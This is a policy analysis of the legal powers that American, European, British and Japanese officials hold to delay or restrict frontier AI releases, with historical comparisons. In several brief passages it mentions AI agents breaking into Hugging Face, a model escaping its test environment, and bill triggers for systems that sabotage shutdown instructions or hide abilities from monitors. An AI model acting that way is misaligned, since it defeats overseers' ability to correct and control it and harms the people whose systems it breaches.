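The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. It usually does this by publishing rules that apply to everyone. But it can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export, by sending it an "is informed" letter, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be used in a restricted way, such as by a foreign military. In August 2022 the bureau used such letters to stop Nvidia selling its best AI chips to China, weeks before it published a general rule.

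The order against Fable 5 seems to have worked the same way. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted it, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the two models, according to The Indian Express (2026). Under a licence requirement, the company has to stop exporting until the bureau grants a licence, although the requirement is not formally a ban.

A letter can take effect immediately and without a hearing. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary court review of agency decisions, though a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the statute.

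Export control fits model safety badly because it governs who receives a technology, not how dangerous the technology is. It would not reach a developer that could limit a hazardous model to verified American citizens. It is also doubtful how far export control covers a model that stays on the developer's computers, since a foreign customer receives only answers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has advised that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had to issue a rule as recently as November to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Anthropic complied with the June order, so no court had to decide whether it was lawful.

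### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the president demand information about industries that matter to national defence. President Biden used this power to demand information in an October 2023 order that made developers report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such demands are a good way to give the government access, because they make developers tell officials about models that officials might otherwise hear of too late.

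The contract power is meant to make companies supply products, so it is poorly suited to stopping a release. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its model Claude without the company's limits on military use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials could perhaps reserve so much of a developer's computing power for government work that it had to delay a public launch, but this would be a strained use of the Act. The criminal penalty for defying a contract order is also small, at most $10,000 or a year in prison.

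### Supply-chain risk designation

Two statutes let the defense secretary exclude a supplier from military work if its products pose a supply-chain risk. The older one concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Under the 2018 Act, the secretary must find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He can act immediately if he also finds an urgent national security interest.

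Hegseth made all these findings about Anthropic on 3 March 2026, four days after announcing the ban on social media. His department then had 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems. A designation can't stop a company from selling to the public, but it can cost the company a lot of money. Anthropic told the court that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

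This power can work against model safety. Hegseth acted because Anthropic insisted on restrictions against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The appeals court that upheld the 2018 Act designation held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating it. On this reading, the government could exclude a developer that sells to the military for the refusal training that makes its model safer.

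### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Deception is usually easier to prove, for example if a developer advertises safety tests it never ran. The FTC can demand documents fairly quickly, but to stop a product without the company's consent, it needs a court injunction or an order from its own proceedings, which often take more than a year.

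FTC cases can end in severe restrictions. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops. But the FTC has been less successful at treating an AI tool as unlawful because of what its users might do. In 2024 it made the company Rytr stop offering a tool for writing customer reviews, on the theory that people could use it to produce fakes. It set the order aside a year later. A developer that describes a model's dangers honestly would therefore have little to fear from the FTC, even if the model were very dangerous.

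California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, generally gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban.

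Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). None of the three states is known to have given an official the power to approve or refuse a release. Their laws are binding, but they mainly require developers to disclose information. A state attorney general could more easily punish a company for lying about a model's risks than for releasing the model.

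### The European Union's new powers

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate a model, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

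Under the Act, the Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled where "necessary and appropriate". It can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about large-scale harm in the EU. These powers fit model safety far better than an export order does, because the Commission can ask for a safeguard first and take the model off the market only if that fails. But providers don't need approval to launch, so a model can be on sale for months while officials wait for documents and run tests.

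The Commission has used only the first of these powers so far. On 29 August it sent its first formal, legally binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked providers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after launch. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI over incidents caused by their AI agents, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. The Commission is not known to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model, or delayed a launch.

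The inquiry may test how early the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules would not apply during testing, but would if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A company could challenge the official's reading in court.

It is also unclear whether the AI Office can judge the models well enough to use its strongest powers. It was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it.

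### Britain and Japan

British officials can compel an AI developer to act only if its model breaks a law on another subject. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can order a company to stop using personal data. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine an online service up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue for failing to protect users from illegal content, and can ask a court to block the service. Neither power covers a model merely because it is very good at hacking.

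The ICO's powers can also work slowly. In October 2023 it threatened to stop Snap from offering its chatbot, My AI, because the company had not properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. Snap had launched the chatbot more than seven months earlier. It kept the product running and carried out a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024.

Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance and advice. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. Japan's privacy commission can issue binding orders about personal data, but when it raised concerns about ChatGPT in June 2023, it only warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without consent.

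### What privacy regulators achieved in Europe

European data protection law offers the best comparison, because its regulators had a strong power from the start and the same products were available in other countries. A national authority can ban a company from processing personal data. A chatbot can hardly run without processing what its users type, so the authority can in effect switch it off.

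On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. It objected that the company had given people no proper notice, had no clear legal basis for training on their data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day and restored access on 28 April. By then it had published more information about how it used data, added a form for Europeans to object to training on their data, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age.

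The underlying model had not changed, and the ban was easy to get around. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. The Garante continued its investigation after the service returned. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

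Regulators delayed the EU launch of Google's Bard without issuing an order. Google opened the chatbot to the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 and to most other countries on 10 May, but left out the EU. It then told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in Europe, that it would launch in the EU in mid-June. The commission replied that it had not received a detailed briefing or the required assessment of privacy risks, and Google put the launch off until 13 July. The company gave users more information and control over their data, and agreed to report back after three months.

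Europeans waited 64 days longer than people in most other countries, but only about a month of that delay came after the commission's objection. Google may have left the EU out in May because it expected questions, or because it was not ready to offer the languages spoken there. If European law caused the whole delay, most people who followed the public dispute in June would have noticed only about half of it.

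Meta's delay was much longer. In June 2024 the company planned to start training its models on Europeans' public posts. The Irish commission asked it to wait, and on 14 June Meta agreed. It also postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, saying that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product. Meta released the assistant in the EU on 20 March 2025, just over nine months later. This version answered only in text, and Meta had not trained it on European users' data. Meta began training on public posts on 27 May 2025, after improving its notices, making it easier to object and adding measures to remove personal details. A German court refused a consumer group's request to stop the training.

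Some of that delay was probably Meta's own choice. It launched the assistant in the EU before it began training on the disputed data, so it cannot have needed that data to launch. Meta launched the British version on 9 October 2024, more than five months before the European one, although Britain's data protection law was still very similar to the EU's. British officials had also asked Meta to pause, but they were satisfied sooner.

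These cases are fairly good evidence that informal requests work when an official could follow them with an order. Google and Meta both waited although the Irish commission had not ordered them to. The regulators could also say what was missing, such as a notice or a form, and the companies could supply it at modest cost. It would be harder to tell a developer what to change in a model that may be able to attack a power grid. The regulators obtained better privacy for users but were not trying to make the models less dangerous, so the delays are little evidence of whether a safety regulator would have known what to ask for.

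### What officials may not threaten

American officials who put pressure on a company may violate its right to free speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to a book distributor about publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban anything, but it reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer visited to ask what he had done, and he stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship even though he was formally free to ignore the letters.

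The court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be unlawful if true. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. Courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The principle can be hard to enforce. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

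A request to hold back a model because it can break into computers is not obviously an attack on speech, and the courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. The two cases would apply much more directly if officials threatened a developer over its public statements or its model's political answers. So officials can probably ask for a delay on safety grounds, and even mention a power they might lawfully use, but they can't use that power to silence a critic.

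Anthropic's lawsuits over the supply-chain designations depended partly on this difference. Hegseth had designated the company under both statutes, so it sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. Lin also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the older statute and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. She did not require the government to buy Anthropic's products.

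A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority agreed Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because contract talks had failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

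One designation is therefore void and the other is in force. In California, Lin granted a permanent injunction, and nothing further had happened there by mid-October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. In Washington, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports both that request and the administration's opposition to it on 18 November. The court is not known to have ruled on the request by early December.

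Even a successful lawsuit may come too late to affect a release. Lin first blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a court. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If Anthropic had sued the morning after the government imposed them and the court had moved just as fast, it would have blocked the controls on the day the government lifted them.

### Do blunt powers help access or punish openness?

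The argument for blunt powers is that developers can ignore an official who can only make requests. Anthropic made its commitments on early access after the export order, and OpenAI probably also accepted customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6 partly because of the order. The European privacy cases also support this argument. A government may also have good reason to be firm with a supplier it depends on. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

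The opposing argument is that companies will tell officials less if what they say can be used against them. Suppose that a developer finds a weakness in its unreleased model and wonders whether to report it. The officials' help in fixing it is worth V. Reporting it raises the chance of an order by d, and an order would cost the developer L. Leaving aside its own wish to do the right thing, the developer reports the weakness only if

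V > d × L.

If d is 5 per cent and an order would cost $200 million, the help must be worth more than $10 million. If officials could instead switch off a single feature, at a cost of $20 million, the help would only have to be worth more than $1 million. A blunt power can therefore discourage honesty even if officials seldom use it.

There is some testimony that this is happening. In Lin's case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment. But they all supported Anthropic, and they were mostly making predictions. Two harsh measures in four months did not end Anthropic's own contact with the government. It kept briefing officials about its models after the designation and promised them earlier access in June. An injunction protected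 it for most of that time, though, and after the export order it may have felt it had little choice.

It seems to matter more whether a company can avoid the punishment by doing what officials ask. Google knew which documents the Irish commission wanted, and could launch Bard once the commission was satisfied. Lin noted that, on the government's own account, Anthropic could not have escaped the designation in February by simply accepting the Pentagon's terms on the day of the deadline. A threat like this gives a developer no reason to comply. It also gives other developers a reason to keep quiet, because officials cited Anthropic's public statements as grounds for distrust. The export order was somewhat better in this respect, because officials lifted it after Anthropic built a new classifier.

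Broad powers therefore make government requests more effective, but they also make developers less candid, especially when officials use them for purposes unrelated to the risk. A narrower power with published conditions would probably secure most of the same compliance with less loss of candour.

### Bills that would add a power to halt releases

Congress is considering several such powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, limit or shut down a system after a serious incident. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities from monitors, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by making the company disable one capability.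 Defying an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The bill would give American officials the intermediate penalties they lacked in June, but it would not let them stop a launch because of an alarming test result. It covers an incident only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system already offered to others, so the bill might not cover even the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The revenue threshold may also be a problem, because a new model cannot have earned $500 million in the previous year unless officials count its predecessors' revenue too.

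The proposed FRONTIER Act could let the government intervene earlier. It would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That is hard to show for a model that has not yet harmed anyone. But the bill would also have government-licensed independent organisations assess developers' practices, which could give the secretary better evidence. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

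Other bills, including the MONITOR Act and the American AI Security Act, would give officials a say before release, without waiting for an emergency. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, pausing work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a level that frontier models passed years ago, until a federal review process exists. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

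None of these bills is close to becoming law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress does not pass by early January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if every member voted.

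## Developers and models that access does not reach

A developer can do everything officials ask and still leave the public no safer, because someone else may supply what it holds back. A rival may release an equally capable model, somebody may publish the weights of one a few months later, or the work may shift to a company that has no arrangement with the government.

Publishing a model's weights is the worst of these outcomes, because nobody can recall them. If a rival releases a closed model, officials at least have a second company to talk to.

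### What a delay buys

The benefit of a delay depends on how soon an equally capable model becomes available without safeguards, and on what defenders do until then. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this period "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards.

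Defenders did use such time in 2026. Anthropic's partners found flaws using Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported a spike in publicly disclosed serious vulnerabilities. The monthly record before Mythos had been about 490. Some of the increase may be because more people were looking for them.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers until then. In October, researchers took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. They used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn the fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

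Open-weight models also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American frontier models blocked the work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

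### How far behind open models are

The latest measurements put the best open-weight models between four and seven months behind the best closed ones.

| What the tests measured | Who measured it, and when | Lag | Earlier lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) |
| Cyber tasks | UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) |
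| Cyber tasks | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | – |

Epoch AI measures general capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model had to score strictly higher, open models would lag closed ones by six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

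UK AISI found the shorter cyber lag on narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 roughly matched models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got only about as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute considers the simulated-attack result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

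Open models' lag in cyber capabilities seems to have shrunk since 2025, but Epoch AI's October figure gives little sign that it is still shrinking. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Neither organisation's cyber results show how far behind open models are in other fields, such as biology.

A developer's own scores can give a different impression of the lag. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at turning vulnerabilities into attacks. Someone who saw only the first score would conclude that GLM-5.3 had no lag, though Epoch AI estimates one of six to seven months.

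### Three weeks against four months

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model on 1 January and an open-weight equivalent will appear on 1 May. Officials ask the developer to delay the public launch by three weeks. The effect of the delay depends on who has the model in the meantime.

| Who gets the closed model, and when | Defenders' head start on people who jailbreak it | Defenders' time before the open equivalent |
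|---|---|---|
| Everyone on 1 January | None | 120 days |
| Everyone on 22 January | None | 99 days |
| Selected defenders on 1 January, the public on 22 January | 21 days | 120 days |

If nobody outside the company has the model during a three-week delay, the public cannot misuse it in that time, but defenders cannot use it to prepare either. A staged release gives defenders early access, and so a head start on anyone who would have to jailbreak the closed model. Neither arrangement delays the release of an equivalent open model. The GPT-5.6 delay was a staged release of 13 days, about a tenth of a four-month lag between closed and open models.

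Delaying the closed model might also delay the open equivalent if its makers rely on distillation, which means training their own model on the closed model's answers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the makers of the open equivalent can't start until the public launch, a three-week delay moves their release to 22 May, and defenders who started on 1 January have 141 days. Delays therefore help defenders more against imitators than against developers who make their own discoveries.

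### The exemption for open models

The White House's framework for early access excludes all open-weight models, according to several press accounts of the government's briefing on 4 August. Axios reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy as sources for the exemption.

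"State of the art" has no clear definition either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

The White House has given no public reason for the exemption. Tech Brew suggested two: safety reviews are fairly ineffective for open-weight models because anyone can strip out the safeguards, and the administration may want American companies to build open models that compete with China's. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said the government is "extremely interested" in building American open-source AI and wants the world to prefer it. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones.

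Officials have good reason not to spend weeks testing safeguards that users can delete, but they could still measure what the model can do, and for an open-weight model they need to do so before release. The desire to compete with China explains the exemption more convincingly than the argument about safeguards does. The gap in capability justifies an exemption only while the gap lasts.

The exemption also creates a bad incentive, because a developer whose closed model would need a review can avoid it by publishing the weights, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The leading companies are very unlikely to give away their main product to save a month. But a company that is behind may already be considering publishing its model to win users, and some observers told Fortune (2026) that the exemption could benefit companies trying to catch up.

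Officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

### Companies without an agreement, and models from abroad

Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies that Axios listed as having testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Both later signed the White House accord, and CNA reports that officials met them on 3 December to discuss it. The accord doesn't require companies to let officials test their models, so officials can be in regular contact with Meta without examining what it is about to release.

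No Chinese developer was on the list. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for China's open models because it relies on voluntary cooperation. American export controls on chips may slow Chinese developers, but can't stop them from publishing a finished model.

Officials can download an open-weight model and test it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and UK AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, and its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder.

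Testers of an open-weight model have one advantage over testers of a closed one because they have the exact version an attacker has. They cannot change the release, but they can tell defenders how much time is left to prepare and tell officials whether there is still any point in holding back an American model. However, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so hospitals and software companies may never see its findings.

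Foreign developers sometimes restrain releases on their own. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking capabilities, and let selected security partners use it in controlled environments first. There is no public sign that American officials asked for the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting ones that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models.

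### How lending moved from banks to other lenders

After American bank supervisors tried to curb risky leveraged lending in 2013, some of it moved to lenders they did not supervise. Leveraged loans are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt, and supervisors worried that banks were making too many risky ones. In March 2013 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued guidance on such lending. It was not a binding rule, but the agencies examined the banks regularly and could cause problems for one that ignored it.

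*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance mainly affected the large banks that supervisors watched most closely, and only after the agencies issued important clarifications in November 2014, about 20 months after the guidance. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbank lenders, which the guidance did not cover.

Some of the risk may have returned to the banks. Kim and colleagues found that the other lenders borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing leveraged lending. A bank that had stopped making a risky loan could so end up lending to the firm that made it. A rough equivalent in AI would be distillation, in which a company outside the government's reach trains its model on the outputs of a model from a company within it. In both cases officials have some indirect influence over the outsider.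 In AI, for instance, they can ask closed developers to detect and block distillation.

The delay before banks responded also suggests that vague requests from supervisors have little effect, even when the supervisors have close contact and strong powers. An AI developer that doesn't know what "state of the art" means is in a similar position to those banks in 2013.

In other respects the comparison is too pessimistic about AI. Another lender with enough money can make the same loan within weeks, but very few companies can train a frontier model, and those behind the leader need months to catch up. A delay in AI therefore gains time that the bank supervisors could not get.

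But displacement can also do more damage in AI than in lending. Kim and colleagues did not find that the other lenders had laxer lending policies than banks, so a loan that moved was not obviously more dangerous. A user who moves from a closed model to an open-weight one, however, leaves most of the safeguards behind. The guidance was also meant to protect the banks themselves, so it could partly succeed even if total lending stayed the same. In AI, however, a stolen database does the same harm whichever developer's model the thief used.

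### When the leaders are enough

Officials may not need access to every developer if only a few companies can make the most dangerous models, which was a reasonable position in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building attacks. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, no open-weight model was close to the American leaders at building attacks. But UK AISI warned that the lag it had measured in open models does not predict whether they will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

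Access to the leading developers can keep a dangerous capability out of circulation only until open models acquire it. Suppose closed models become skilled enough to attack hospitals effectively in April, and open models do in October. Until October, officials can restrain every such model by talking to a handful of companies. After that, they can still hold back the leaders' newer and more capable models, but not the ability to attack hospitals. With that lag, access gives society about six months to prepare for each new danger, which is enough in this case only if hospitals can repair their systems that quickly.

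Attackers may not need the best model. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Weaker models can also be much cheaper. One long attempt at UK AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

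Access to the leading developers also stops being enough if a company outside the arrangement overtakes them, or if someone steals the weights of a leading model. Officials can test the models an outside company publishes to see whether it is catching up, but they may not learn of a theft until someone uses the stolen model.

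## Earlier reviews before release under weak law

Long before frontier models existed, American officials had to judge risky products before their release, often with little power to stop them. Four cases are well enough documented to compare: a sedative, thousands of new industrial chemicals, research on secret codes and two papers on bird flu. They help to test whether the legal default, meaning what happens if officials do nothing, matters more than how much contact officials have with those seeking release. The default can be release, where the product goes ahead unless officials object, or delay, where it waits until they approve.

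### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The company had to show that the drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the agency the month before. In an oral history interview for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors expected no problems with a sleeping pill. She also recalled that reviewers got a reminder on the 59th day because a drug they forgot about could go on sale, which she understood had happened once.

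Refusing a drug outright required a formal hearing, but reviewers could restart the 60-day period by writing to the company that its application was incomplete and listing the deficiencies. They did this several times with thalidomide, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

Kelsey and her two fellow reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found deficiencies. The drug seemed almost harmless to animals, but perhaps only because they absorbed so little of it. Many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. In early 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen the letter but had not mentioned it when they spoke on the phone.

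Kelsey and her colleagues reasoned that if the drug could damage an adult's nerves within months, it might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. They asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell was unwilling to run a study. It offered to put a warning on the label but never quite satisfied the FDA.

On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. This is a very clear case of official restraint, because Merrell could have started selling the drug in early November 1960, nearly 13 months before the news from Germany, if the FDA had stayed silent. The company plainly would have done so. It had five tons ready in American warehouses (Warsh (2018)),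 and Murray told the FDA he wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, the best season for sedatives.

Kelsey described her objections as largely theoretical, and she was surprised when others discovered the birth defects. She only had to notice that evidence of safety was missing, and evidence of harm arrived from Europe during the resulting delay.

Close contact with the company did much less. In Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Warsh describes Murray's long lunches and martinis with FDA staff at a time when most applications simply passed. Kelsey thought the lunches had ended before she arrived, but Murray still called and visited often. Despite all this contact, the FDA did not promptly learn about the nerve damage or how many Americans were already taking the drug.

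Merrell could not sell thalidomide while its application was pending, but the law let it distribute the drug for testing. The company gave over 2.5 million "investigational" tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant. The company told some doctors that the drug was about to go on sale and that they need not bother much with records. Merrell had given the FDA a list of only 30 or 40 investigators. The agency received the full list in April 1962, after the company had withdrawn its application. The FDA eventually found about 17 affected births in the United States. In roughly half of them, the mother had obtained the drug abroad.

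Later that year Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug and to show that it worked. New rules also made them submit safety information before testing a drug on people.

The investigational tablets resemble an AI company's preview for selected customers, which can give many people access to a model before its public launch. Kelsey, however, could wait for reports of harm from Europe, where people had been taking thalidomide for years. AI developers usually launch a frontier model in many countries at about the same time, so officials who simply wait may learn nothing new.

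### New chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could then go ahead unless the EPA acted. They had to submit any safety test results they already had, but did not have to run tests. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. Testing could take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it might reveal risks that the company would then have to report.

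The EPA estimated a chemical's toxicity from test data on similar molecules. It believed this method raised false alarms more often than it missed real dangers, though nobody had fully validated it. After a first screening, only about 20 per cent of notices went through a detailed review.

If the EPA had too little information about a chemical, it could restrict the chemical until the company supplied more. But it first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts would reach people or the environment. The agency therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could require better data.

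GAO counted what had happened to the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted by 2005.

| Result | Number of chemicals |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew its notice | over 1,600 |
| The EPA ordered controls or further testing | over 1,200 |
| The EPA required a fresh notice before any significant new use | about 570 |
| The EPA imposed immediate restrictions by rule | 4 |

In all, some action was taken to reduce the risks of over 3,500 chemicals, or about 11 per cent. EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* gives a figure of about 10 per cent.

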